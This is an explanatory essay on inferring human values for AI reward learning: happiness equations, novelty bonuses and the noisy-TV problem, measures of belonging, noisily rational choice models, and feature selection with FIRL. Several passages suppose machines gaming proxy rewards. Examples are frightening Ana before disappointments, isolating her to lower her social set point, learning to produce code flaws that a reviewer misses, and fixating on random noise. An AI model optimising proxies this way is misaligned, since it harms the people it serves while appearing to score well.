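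Researchers still adapt the equation to new tasks. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* tests versions with extra terms for a partner's results and for inequality between the two players. But none of these versions can score Ana's evenings, because each needs a reward for every event, and an evening with friends has no amount in pounds attached. To assign an amount, researchers would already need to know how much she values friends, film and travel, which is what they were trying to learn. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues also warn that the equation's terms describe a choice between a certain and an uncertain outcome, while in real life every outcome may be uncertain.

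The equation also becomes unreliable when a machine tries to raise the result. Rutledge and colleagues point out that a passenger should be happier about a one-hour flight delay after first hearing that there is a 50% chance of a six-hour one. If we treat each hour of delay as the loss of €1, the replication's weights give a change in happiness of −0.14 for an unannounced one-hour delay. After the warning, the expected delay is three hours and the actual delay is two hours better, so the change is 0.06 × (−3) + 0.15 × 2 = +0.12. Rutledge and colleagues note that low expectations also make people less happy while they wait, which limits the benefit. A machine that maximised this quantity could still learn to frighten Ana with a worse possibility before every small disappointment.

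### Drugs and habituation as tests of pleasure

The happiness equation describes how ratings change in a game. Two other accounts are attempts to define pleasure. We can compare all three by the scores they would give to a drug and to something a person has got used to.

One account treats pleasure as the part of an experience that feels good. Peter Carruthers argues that all emotions share a single dimension of feeling, called *valence*, which runs from bad to good. His evidence, which *Values, Valence, and Alignment* quotes at length, includes the finding that the painkiller Tylenol dulls grief and pleasure as well as physical pain. He adds that the brain may use valence as a common scale for comparing options that seem to have nothing in common. That would make valence an attractive feature, since a single number would cover both a good meal and a good joke. The post also proposes, as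 a bet on future neuroscience, that a person's values are what the brain computes by combining many such signals. At present nobody can read valence off a brain scan accurately enough to measure how pleasant an evening was, so in practice researchers have to ask people.

The other account identifies pleasure with a reward signal, the internal feedback a brain uses to learn what to pursue. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin examines whether machines should take human rewards as their target. He sees some reason for optimism, since a life full of reward would include real friendships if people need them to get much reward from social contact. But the brain generates its own reward signals, so electrodes could in principle produce them without any friendships. He also notes that people seem to have several systems for learning values, which may not share one reward function.

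In the cocaine experiment, the low dose produced no feeling that its users could report, so an account based on felt quality correctly gives it a score of zero. An account that used dopamine as the reward signal could be wrong about addicted people, because Robinson and Berridge hold that their dopamine response to drug cues can grow while their enjoyment declines. The happiness equation has no term for a drug, but a drug can change its weights. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* cites a later experiment by Rutledge and others in which a drug that raised dopamine made prediction errors affect happiness more strongly. This doesn't fully fit the idea that dopamine affects only wanting, although being happy about a win may not be the same as liking a taste.

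A drug that feels wonderful, by contrast, should score high for pleasure, because the pleasure is real. If that makes an evening of drugs look like the best plan for Ana, the reward function may be wrong elsewhere, perhaps because it lacks a feature for friendship or health. Redefining pleasure to exclude the drug would hide that error.

The equation also handles habituation poorly. If someone receives a guaranteed €0.20 in every round, the effects add up to 0.14 × 0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 0.15, and predicted happiness stays higher by that amount for as long as the payments continue. But people tend to get used to lasting improvements. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that expectations would gradually rise to match, but their equation doesn't include this. Treating pleasure as only the prediction error would create the opposite problem, because a morning coffee that Ana fully expected would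 give her no pleasure.

Asking Ana avoids both mistakes, since she can say that she still enjoys the coffee but less than she did at first. But if she rates her new flat 9 in January and 7 in June, the ratings alone don't show whether she enjoys it less or has changed her idea of what deserves a 9.

### Measuring novelty

Most formal measures of novelty come from research on machines that explore. A machine in a maze may receive no reward until it finds the exit, so researchers add a bonus for seeing something new. The total reward is the ordinary reward plus β times the bonus, where β sets how much the bonus counts. These bonuses are the most exact definitions of novelty available, though researchers never meant them to describe what people enjoy.

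The simplest measure of novelty is a *visit-count bonus*. The machine counts how often it has encountered each situation and receives a bonus that shrinks as the count grows, commonly 1/√N for the Nth visit. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

Another bonus grows with *prediction error*, the difference between what the machine predicts it will see next and what it then sees. The bonus is small in a familiar corridor because the machine can predict what it will see there.

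*Information gain* measures how much an observation changes what the machine believes. If p(θ) describes its beliefs about how the world works before seeing data D, and p(θ | D) describes them afterwards, the gain is

IG = KL(p(θ | D) ‖ p(θ)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the beliefs haven't changed. *Learning progress* is easier to compute. It is the machine's prediction error before an update to its model minus its error afterwards.

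A screen of random dots shows how these measures differ. Suppose the screen has 20 cells, and each turns black or white at random every second. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns, but anyone who has watched the screen for a minute would say it shows nothing new. The table gives the values for a machine that treats the cells as independent and starts with no information about how often each one is black. For prediction error, white counts as 0 and black as 1, and the machine starts by predicting that every cell will be white.

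| Measure | First view | After 100 views | After 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the exact pattern is new, earning the full visit-count bonus | 100% | 99.99% | 91% |
| Average squared prediction error per cell | 0.5 | about 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected information gain from the next view | 5.6 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.0001 bits |

After 100,000 views, which take nearly 28 hours, most patterns are still new by the count. Prediction error falls at first, as the machine learns to predict a value halfway between black and white, but it can never drop below 0.25 because each cell is half a unit away from that prediction. Information gain falls almost to nothing. Learning progress stops because the error no longer changes.

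A visit count can pass this test if it groups all the patterns into one situation, "the screen is showing static". Someone then has to decide which differences to ignore. They would have to decide whether Ana's evening counts as new when a familiar restaurant has a new menu, or when she sees the same film with different friends.

Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a machine that gets stuck in front of a television showing static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) traces the television version to a 2018 paper by Burda and colleagues and the underlying difficulty to Schmidhuber's 1991 work. The television may already be on, or the machine may hold the remote control and keep changing the channel. In both cases, the machine fails to distinguish uncertainty that more data would reduce (*epistemic* uncertainty) from randomness that no amount of data would reduce (*aleatoric*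 uncertainty).

The problem still affects recent methods. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), one room of a four-room maze contained a number that changed at random at every step. An agent with a bonus based on prediction error spent about two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a particular goal. The noise lowered the first agent's success rate only modestly, by about 11%, compared with 8% for the second. The goal gave the second agent a reason to leave the room, so the comparison doesn't show that it had a better measure of novelty.

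Hou and colleagues use learning progress instead. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the log of this estimate minus the log of the actual new error. The second network is necessary because comparing the model with a single earlier version can give a negative result by chance, even when it has learned something. They report that in mazes and Atari games with added noise, their agent explored more of the maze and scored higher in the games than agents with other bonuses.

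They also prove that, under their assumptions about the noise, their bonus is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. These results don't quite establish their claim that the bonus rises with information gain, because a lower limit allows a large bonus when the gain is small. *CIG* (2026) continues work on the problem by testing a bonus based on information gain in mazes where the agent can refresh the random picture whenever it likes but can't control what appears.

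Learning progress may also be closer to what interests people. Hou and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people exploring a task kept track of how much they were learning, and Butlin mentions theories that learning progress is itself rewarding. If those theories are right, a feature for learning progress would measure something people seek for its own sake.

The formulas measure what is new to the learner that computes them, which here is the machine serving Ana rather than Ana herself. A machine that has read thousands of restaurant reviews may learn nothing from a Georgian restaurant that Ana would find completely new, so the feature needs a model of what Ana can already predict. The machine could also raise her learning progress by enrolling her in one beginners' class after another, since people usually improve fastest at the start, but she might reasonably complain that every week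 felt the same.

### Measuring belonging

Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary's *The Need to Belong* (1995) describes belonging as a need for frequent, pleasant contact with a few other people, within a lasting bond in which each person cares about the other's welfare. This definition is more demanding than "time with people" because it requires both the contact and the bond. Pleasant chats with strangers don't meet it because there is no bond, and neither does a relationship with a loving sister who lives abroad and rarely calls, because there is too little contact.

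They also set out criteria for calling this a fundamental need and not just a common preference. For instance, it should apply to everyone, people should suffer if they can't satisfy it, and it shouldn't be a by-product of some other motive. People should also seek less contact once they have enough, and a new relationship should be able to partly replace a lost one. The last two criteria matter for measurement because they imply that the tenth hour of company in a day is worth less than the first, and that a feature shouldn't depend on one particular friend.

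The easiest measure is contact hours, which a phone or calendar can record. It returns a number for almost any evening, but it gives a high score to the packed train. A simple version of the two-part definition fixes that:

B = Σ hᵢ × pᵢ × bᵢ

For each person i whom Ana meets, h is the number of hours, p is how pleasant the contact was (from −1 to 1) and b is the strength of the bond (from 0 to 1). Three hours with her sister, at p = 0.8 and b = 1, score 3 × 0.8 × 1 = 2.4. Half an hour on a train with forty strangers scores zero, because every b is zero. The difficulty is now in measuring b, since calendars don't record whether someone cares about Ana's welfare.

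A *social-homeostasis* model assumes that each person has a set point for social contact, and that having less or more than that makes them want to seek people out or be alone. If Ana's set point is ten hours a week, she will want more company in a week with only four hours and a quiet evening in a week with sixteen. This explains why she might accept an invitation on Monday and refuse the same one on Sunday. But a simple version still measures contact in hours, and the set point may move. If long isolation lowered it, a machine could close the gap by keeping Ana away from people until her set point fell to match the little contact she had.

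Loneliness scales use questions about the experience itself, so they are better at capturing a bond that only Ana can feel. But as with any questionnaire, we can't use them to score next Friday without predicting her answers. A loneliness score can also improve for the wrong reason. If Tylenol dulls the pain of grief, as Carruthers's evidence suggests, it might make Ana feel less lonely even though she has no new friends.

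In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a way to compare these measures. They asked 981 people to talk to OpenAI's ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness on an eight-question scale and separately measured how much participants socialised with real people.

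In Fang and colleagues' four-week study, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less, after allowing for time spent with the chatbot. Using contact hours to measure belonging would therefore have shown a small loss, even though the loneliness scale showed a small gain. The two measures agreed better when the researchers compared heavy users with light ones. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end and socialised less, even after allowing for their starting levels. A feature that counted any conversation, including with the chatbot, could have given the heaviest users a higher score for company even though they were lonelier.

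The study can't show that long conversations with a chatbot make people lonely. Participants chose how long to talk, so lonelier people may have talked more. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain why loneliness fell. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) includes such a group in its design, assigning people at random to the companion chatbot Replika or to an activity without AI.

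The direction of cause matters less when choosing a feature, because minutes of conversation are a misleading measure of belonging even if loneliness leads people to talk to chatbots. The differences were small, though, and the average participant spent only 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, so the study is a weak test of what hours of daily use would do.

We can learn a little about the quality of contact from the random assignment. With time held equal, people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, although talking about one's feelings sounds more like friendship than talking about the history of technology. People in the two voice groups were slightly less lonely than those who typed. These comparisons may be biased, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people talked, which was itself affected by the group they were assigned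 to (4.35 minutes a day for text and 6.16 for the expressive voice).

By Baumeister and Leary's definition, a chatbot can provide frequent, pleasant contact, but it provides no belonging unless it also cares about the user's welfare. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who saw chatbots as more humanlike often reported less loneliness. A loneliness scale would count that as an improvement, but the formula for B would not if b is zero. Whoever sets b has to decide whether the user's feeling of being cared for is enough.

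### Learning a concept from examples

People recognise good company without a formula, and a model could perhaps learn to do the same from situations that people have labelled, much as the robots learned features from people's demonstrations. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this idea on moral concepts. They collected people's judgements of written descriptions of actions, covering ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness, and used them to reward agents for choosing well. They also compared how similar the actions were according to people and according to language models. Agents whose measures of similarity were closer to people's did better on new actions and made safer choices while still learning.

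This is encouraging, because a model that already groups situations roughly as people do needs fewer labels. Once trained, it would also provide the number needed in every situation, as long as the situation can be described to it. But how well its scores agree with human judgement depends on which situations people labelled.

Suppose Ana labels 50 evenings by whether she had good company. The evenings she labels "good company" are all restaurant dinners with friends, and she spent the rest alone at home. A model could fit every label by learning to recognise restaurants. To rule that out, she would need to label a dinner alone in a restaurant and an evening at home with her sister. A party where she knew nobody would separate company from the number of people present, and a miserable evening with a close friend who needed her help would separate it from pleasure. Whoever picks these examples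 uses the distinctions a definition would have spelled out: contact, pleasantness, a lasting bond and mutual concern. If each can be present or absent, there are 16 combinations, of which an ordinary diary may contain only three or four.

The wording and timing of the question also matter. If Ana labels how pleasant an evening will be before it happens, her answer will partly reflect wanting. If she does it during the evening, her answer will be closer to liking. If she does it afterwards, her answer will depend on memory, which tends to give extra weight to the best or worst moment and to the end. Rutledge and colleagues cite research in which patients remembered a painful medical procedure as less unpleasant when doctors prolonged it with a less painful final stage. A model trained on such memories could learn to rate experiences with more total pain as better.

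A few examples are usually enough to teach the difference between red and blue, because hardly anything besides colour affects the answer. Good company is harder to teach, because whether an evening counts as good company may depend on how honest people were, who felt left out, or whether someone wanted to be alone. Each of these factors needs its own examples, and the people labelling them may disagree.

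A machine that searches for the highest score will also tend to find situations unlike any that people labelled, where the model's score is partly a guess. Researchers can show people those situations, collect new labels and retrain the model. This helps with mistakes that people recognise when they see them, but not with situations on which they have no settled view, such as an evening that Ana spends talking happily to a chatbot that she believes cares about her.

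## Choosing the behavioural data and a model of how people choose

Once every property on the list has a feature, researchers need behavioural data to learn the weights. They can record what people do anyway, or ask them to compare options, correct a machine or explain a choice. They also need a *choice model*, an assumption about how a person's values produce their actions, including their errors. A mistake in the data or the choice model can lead researchers to drop a property that matters or keep one that doesn't.

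### Recorded actions, comparisons and corrections

Recorded actions are usually the easiest data to collect. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans mention Facebook's logs, which hold trillions of data points, as well as videos, novels and history books. A log of Ana's evenings can also reveal a property that she would never think to mention. But nobody designed the situations in the log to test particular properties, so we may learn little about any one property from most of her evenings.

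Logs are also harder to interpret than they look. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Having software label the blow as a chosen action means assuming that it reflects his values. Logs can also omit the consequences of an action. A website may record that a student reads course notes every night but not that she passes an exam as a result, so she could appear to be reading for its own sake.

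With comparisons, researchers choose the options, so they can offer Ana two evenings that differ only in travel time, a pair her log may never contain. Each question takes some of her time, though, and her answer shows only which evening she prefers, not by how much. She may also choose differently when the evenings are real.

A correction changes something a machine has done or planned. For example, someone pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, or Ana moves a dinner from nine o'clock to seven. Most of the plan stays the same, so only a few properties could explain the change. Corrections require a machine that already makes plans and a person who watches it, and they provide no information about properties that the machine happens to handle well.

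Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared these kinds of data by how many sets of weights each left possible, assuming that people make no errors. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations (complete examples of good behaviour) ruled out the most sets, because each one implies that every step was at least as good as the alternatives. A comparison or a correction rules out only the weights that rank two courses of action the wrong way round. With unlimited feedback of a single kind, comparisons ruled out the most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations, because comparisons can rank a mediocre evening above a bad one, while demonstrations show only the best behaviour. The five-item test favours demonstrations somewhat, since giving one usually takes longer than answering a question.

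### Asking which feature mattered

If Ana prefers dinner with friends to a film at home, researchers can ask her why. Peng, Sun and colleagues tested this approach with imaginary mushrooms in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024). Each mushroom had six features, such as colour, smell and weight, each with three possible values. In the fullest version, people said which of two mushrooms was better, compared them feature by feature, and described in words which features had mattered.

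The method treats any feature that a person leaves out of the description as irrelevant to that choice. A program swaps the two mushrooms' values for the omitted features and assumes that the person would still give the same answer. If someone mentions only colour and shape, swapping different combinations of the other four features can produce up to 2⁴ − 1 = 15 extra training pairs from one answer.

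The swaps use only values that appear in the original pair. This is sensible because people often leave out a feature when the options don't differ on it. If both of Ana's evenings are safe, she won't mention safety, and swapping the two equal values changes nothing. A program that gave omitted features arbitrary values might predict that she would still choose the dinner if it were unsafe.

In simulations with perfect answers, the full method needed fewer pairs to learn accurate rewards than learning from ordinary comparisons did. Its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered, which suggests it may help with a long list that has many irrelevant entries. It also outperformed ordinary comparisons in a flight-booking task with eight features and 20 reward functions, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from people's written descriptions.

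Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each of three kinds of question, and asked each person 30 questions. The full method again learned faster than ordinary comparisons. People who used it didn't take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Those who compared every feature without writing a description took longer and found the task harder. Peng and colleagues think describing what matters is more natural than judging every feature, but chance differences between the groups could also explain the result.

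The researchers gave the 36 people a reward function, taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, and asked them to answer according to it rather than their own tastes. The participants therefore knew exactly which features mattered, whereas Ana may not know why she enjoyed an evening, or may not want to admit it. The study shows that feature-level answers are very useful when they are accurate, but it did not test how accurately people describe their own preferences.

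*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from ten simulated tasks, including walking robots and cars in traffic. It compares six kinds of feedback, two of which describe groups of similar situations instead of single episodes. These two generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. But a program calculated all the feedback from the true reward, and each description was the average reward of its group, which is more precise than anything a person could supply.

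### What has to vary in the data

No method can learn a property's weight unless the property varies in the data, and not always together with another one. Both conditions can easily fail:

- Ana was never in pain during the three months of her log, so any weight on pain fits it.
- Ana drinks wine at every concert and never otherwise, so her log fits a love of wine as well as a love of music.

For comparisons, let d = φ(A) − φ(B) be the row of feature differences between two options. Adding a row of numbers v to the weights leaves every prediction unchanged if v·d = 0 for every pair in the data. The data can therefore determine all the weights only if this holds for no v except zero, which requires at least as many different pairs as there are features.

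Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give an example in which a child scores four stories. The features are rule-breaking (r), non-linear storytelling (n), scariness (s) and moral lessons (m), and the child's scores give four equations:

r + m = −3
n + m = 1
s + m = 0
3n + 2m = 4

The second and fourth equations give n = 2 and m = −1, and the others then give r = −2 and s = 1. The child likes non-linear storytelling and some scariness, and dislikes moral lessons and rule-breaking. Four stories are enough because the child's scores are exact and the stories combine the features in different enough ways. Real answers contain errors, so researchers would need many more stories.

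In another of their examples, a reviewer scores pieces of code, one of which contains a security flaw she doesn't notice. The pieces differ in whether they contain a flaw, but not in whether she thinks they do. Her scores therefore fit any weight on security flaws, including a positive one, so a machine trained on them could learn to produce flaws. Adding a piece of code with a flaw she does notice solves the problem, provided the researchers know what she believed about each piece.

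More data from the same source wouldn't help with either of Ana's problems. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof of this. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records, but the best action differs between them. A program that sees only the records has the same chance of picking each action in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds can't add up to more than 100%, so in at least one of them it is right no more than half the time. The paper points out that a reliable statement from the person, an intervention or a justified assumption can distinguish the two worlds. In Ana's case, someone could ask her about the concerts or give her a ticket to one where the bar is closed.

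Varying the setting also helps machines learn rewards. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Their method first picks environments that rule out different sets of weights, then picks the feedback to collect in each. In new environments, the rewards it learned led to better behaviour than rewards learned from the same amount of feedback spread evenly.

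### Noisily rational choice

The usual choice model assumes that people are *noisily rational*: they tend to choose what they value most but make random errors. The probability that someone chooses option c is

P(c) = exp(β R(c)) ÷ Σ exp(β R(c′)).

The sum runs over every option c′ that the person had, including c. The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option, and researchers often call it the rationality or confidence parameter. With two options, the formula becomes σ(β(R(A) − R(B))), which is the formula for pairwise comparisons with the difference multiplied by β.

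Ana's dinner scored 2 points more than her film. When β = 0, she picks at random. She picks the dinner 73% of the time when β = 0.5, 88% when β = 1, and 99.8% when β = 3.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains that the same formula covers the other kinds of data, and only the set of options changes. For a comparison, the set contains the two evenings on offer. For a demonstration, it contains every course of action the person could have taken, and for a correction, every correction they could have made.

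Because β always multiplies the reward, doubling β and halving every weight gives identical predictions. Researchers therefore usually fix β at 1, which makes careless choices look like weak values. Suppose Ana's true weight on company is 1, but she answers questions late at night with β = 0.25. The fitted weight will be about 0.25, and a selection rule that drops every weight below 0.3 would remove company from the list. The ratios between her weights would still be right, so it is safer to judge each weight relative to the others. Researchers who combine her log with her answers should also estimate a separate β for each source.

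### Wrong assumptions about options, knowledge and plans

Random errors tend to average out over many choices, but systematic ones don't. Steinhardt and Evans describe three ways a wrong choice model leads to wrong inferences about values.

The first is a mistake about the person's options. If the sum in the formula includes a play that was sold out every night, Ana will appear to dislike the theatre. Mistakes about what people know have a similar effect. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, and the model assumes they knew, they will appear to want a walk.

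In their most detailed example, which concerns planning, a woman has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work that takes 1 point of effort, and she waits until the last day. Finishing later brings a slightly smaller reward, so a perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. Steinhardt and Evans fitted a model that assumed rational choice with random errors. After six days of waiting, the model put a very high probability on the reward for finishing being less than 1. When she finished on the ninth day, the estimate returned to roughly its starting point, because the model could fit the whole sequence only by treating her choices as very erratic.

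A different assumption explains her behaviour without supposing that she doesn't care. In *hyperbolic discounting*, a person divides the value of anything D days away by 1 + kD, where k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1 and finishing brings her 2.5 points the day after she does the work. On any given day, her two main options are worth:

- work today: −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25
- work tomorrow: −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33

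She waits, intending to work tomorrow, and makes the same calculation the next day. On the ninth day she can no longer wait, and 0.25 is better than nothing, so she does the work. Finishing is worth two and a half times the effort to her, but from the first day she waits, the rational model would imply that it is worth less than the effort. When Steinhardt and Evans fitted a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

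A correct model of someone's plans doesn't always predict much better than a wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a small error in how the task leads to it could do worse. If selection keeps whichever features predict best, it might keep boredom as a feature and drop the goal. The mistake would show when a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first model would predict that the person keeps doing the boring task.

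Researchers could try to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this by training a network to imitate how a person plans. This sometimes gave better estimates of the reward than a wrong assumption about the bias did. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the approximation reduced accuracy by much more than learning the bias improved it. The paper recommends a compromise between learning from data and using what is known about human biases.

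A bias can even help researchers infer rewards if they model it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so researchers can't tell from the move which one is. An optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, and so reveals which it is.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from irrationality

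All these corrections rely on knowing something about how the person chooses. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if we assume nothing about how the person chooses and try to learn both the values and the biases from behaviour.

They call a person's complete behaviour, including what the person would do in every possible situation, a *policy*, π. A *planner*, p, is whatever turns a reward function R into a policy, so that p(R) = π. It contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Even if we know the whole policy, many pairs of planner and reward produce it:

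- The person values nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The person values only doing exactly what π prescribes, and the planner maximises that reward at each step.
- The person values not doing what π prescribes, and the planner minimises that reward at each step.

For any reward function, there is a planner that fits the person's behaviour. Any true pair (p, R) has a reversed pair (−p, −R) that fits equally well, in which the person wants the opposite of what they really want and is systematically bad at getting it. In the appendix to their paper, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob, who is betting confidently. Two exactly opposite rewards explain the call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand.

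Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The three strange pairs above are simple by this measure because each needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair probably needs a longer program, since it also has to specify every bias and its strength. If so, someone who preferred the simplest pair would choose one of the strange ones.

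This is the weakest part of the argument, and they present it as a conjecture. People are complicated, so the true pair must be too, but so must the policy. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might be one that describes their aims and limitations. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because it needs only two extra minus signs. A strict preference for shorter programs might still rule it out, but such small differences in length depend on the programming language.

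Varied data can solve the problem of the concerts and the wine but not this one, which remains even if we know what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

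We also need what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people value, or about what counts as rational, that we can't derive from observing behaviour. Researchers who use noisily rational choice already make one when they require β to be positive. With β = −1 and the sign of every weight reversed, the formula gives the same probabilities as before, so we can't rule out from Ana's log that she hates company and reliably chooses what she hates. We reject this possibility because we assume that people tend to choose what they value.

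*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the impossibility result concerns learning the reward and the choice model together from a single stream of data. Ordinary IRL avoids this problem by assuming a choice model, but a wrong assumption introduces errors.

Few people would object to assuming that β is positive, but stronger assumptions are more controversial. Economists assume rational behaviour when they infer preferences from purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approximation often acceptable, but say that people can take it too far. According to Steinhardt and Evans, various authors suggest trusting the choices people make after enough reflection, for example after consulting experts or trying out the options. Steinhardt and Evans see this as a possible link between behaviour and values, but say that turning it into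 a safe and practical algorithm remains difficult.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers whether a few labelled examples, such as one situation marked as showing a bias, might be enough for a machine to learn human preferences. In his optimistic scenario, the machine learns roughly what a preference is from these examples, and can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. For example, in anchoring, an irrelevant number changes how much someone will pay. He thinks this bias is formally very close to a taste, so a machine might put the two in the same category. He doesn't say which scenario is more likely.

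In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggests using what people approve of as well as what they do. If Ana spends every evening on her phone but disapproves of it, the difference may reveal a bias. Someone still has to judge whether her behaviour or her disapproval is closer to her values, since she might disapprove only because her friends would.

### How an addiction or a habit can pass as a value

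Selection usually keeps features that predict choices, and an addiction predicts them very well. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones. Standard IRL would therefore infer that he values smoking, however much data it had.

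A small addition to the choice model makes the difficulty explicit. Suppose a smoker accepts a cigarette 90% of the time, and accepting and refusing are otherwise equal. The model can include both a weight w on smoking and a term h for the pull of the habit, which affects his choices but isn't part of his reward function:

P(accepts) = σ(w + h)

Since σ(2.2) is about 0.90, the data establish only that w + h = 2.2. One solution is w = 2.2 and h = 0, meaning he values smoking. Another is w = −1 and h = 3.2, meaning he would be better off without it by his own standards. A machine acting on the first reward function would offer him cigarettes, and one acting on the second would help him stop.

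Dropping smoking from the list would be a mistake even if the second solution is right, because the model would attribute smoking's influence to another feature, such as time with colleagues outside. Researchers therefore need to keep smoking in the model that predicts his choices and decide separately how much of its effect belongs in his reward function. The same applies to milder habits, such as Ana reaching for her phone. To decide, researchers can ask people what they would want for themselves on reflection, or look for signs that they enjoy what they keep choosing, since people can want something without liking it.

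## Selecting properties from recorded actions

Ana's log of 90 evenings is too short to estimate 200 weights reliably, so researchers can't simply fit a weight for every candidate property and drop those near zero. They need a method that favours a small number of candidates from the start. The three algorithms below, published between 2010 and 2024, do this in different ways.

### Building combinations with a tree

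*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, an algorithm that starts with a large collection of simple candidates and builds a reward function from combinations of them. Combinations matter because a driver may be happy to go fast and not mind being near a police car, but avoid doing both at once. A weighted sum can express this only if it has a feature for the combination. But 30 yes-or-no candidates form 435 pairs, or 1,740 if either member can be negated ("fast and *not* near a police car"), so listing every combination in advance would make the list far too long.

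FIRL builds only the combinations it needs, by repeating two steps:

1. It gives every situation a score under which the recorded actions are the best ones available. Many sets of scores would do, so it picks the one closest to what its current features can express. This is a quadratic program, a standard kind of problem in which a computer minimises a squared distance subject to constraints.
2. It fits a regression tree to those scores. The tree splits the situations with one candidate at a time, choosing splits that separate high scores from low ones. Each branch ends in a combination of answers, such as "fast, near a police car", and these combinations become the features for the next round.

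A candidate that never helps separate high scores from low ones doesn't appear in the tree, so it drops out. In the driving example, the colour of the road would drop out and the distance to the nearest police car would stay. For Ana, the tree might first split evenings by whether friends were there, and then split the evenings with friends by whether she was rested. It would then include "company on a rested evening" even though nobody had listed that property.

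Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with many irrelevant candidate features. One simulated expert, the "lawful" driver, drove fast but not in the right-hand lane. They compared FIRL with Abbeel and Ng's method and with maximum-margin planning, which finds weights that score the recorded route above the alternatives by a clear margin. Neither of these methods selects features. The table gives the results for the lawful driver. The last column shows how far each learned driver's average feature values were from the expert's, so lower is better.

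| Driver | Actions mispredicted | Average speed | Distance from expert's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 2.41 | 0 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.31 | 0.025 |
| Maximum-margin planning | 27.0% | 1.07 | 0.111 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 1.05 | 0.202 |
| Random | 42.7% | 1.05 | 0.220 |

FIRL and maximum-margin planning produced very different driving, although FIRL's lead looks small in the first column. FIRL's driver kept close to the expert's speed, while the drivers from the other two methods averaged about 1.06, close to the minimum speed of 1. The results were similar for a second expert, the "outlaw", who drove fast except near police cars.

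Average speed isn't a good test either. Levine and colleagues took a version of maximum-margin planning that builds extra features and started it with a single feature, for driving at speed 1. The driver it learned from the lawful expert matched the expert's average speed of 2.41 exactly, but sometimes sped in the right-hand lane. The driver it learned from the outlaw often sped near police cars. The starting feature also gave the method an advantage, because Levine and colleagues chose it knowing that the other methods went wrong by driving at speed 1. Withholding most of the candidate features at the start therefore didn't remove the need for selection.

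A reward built from named candidates also transfers easily to new environments. Levine and colleagues point out that it applies wherever the candidates are defined, and their videos show the learned drivers on a stretch of highway not used in training.

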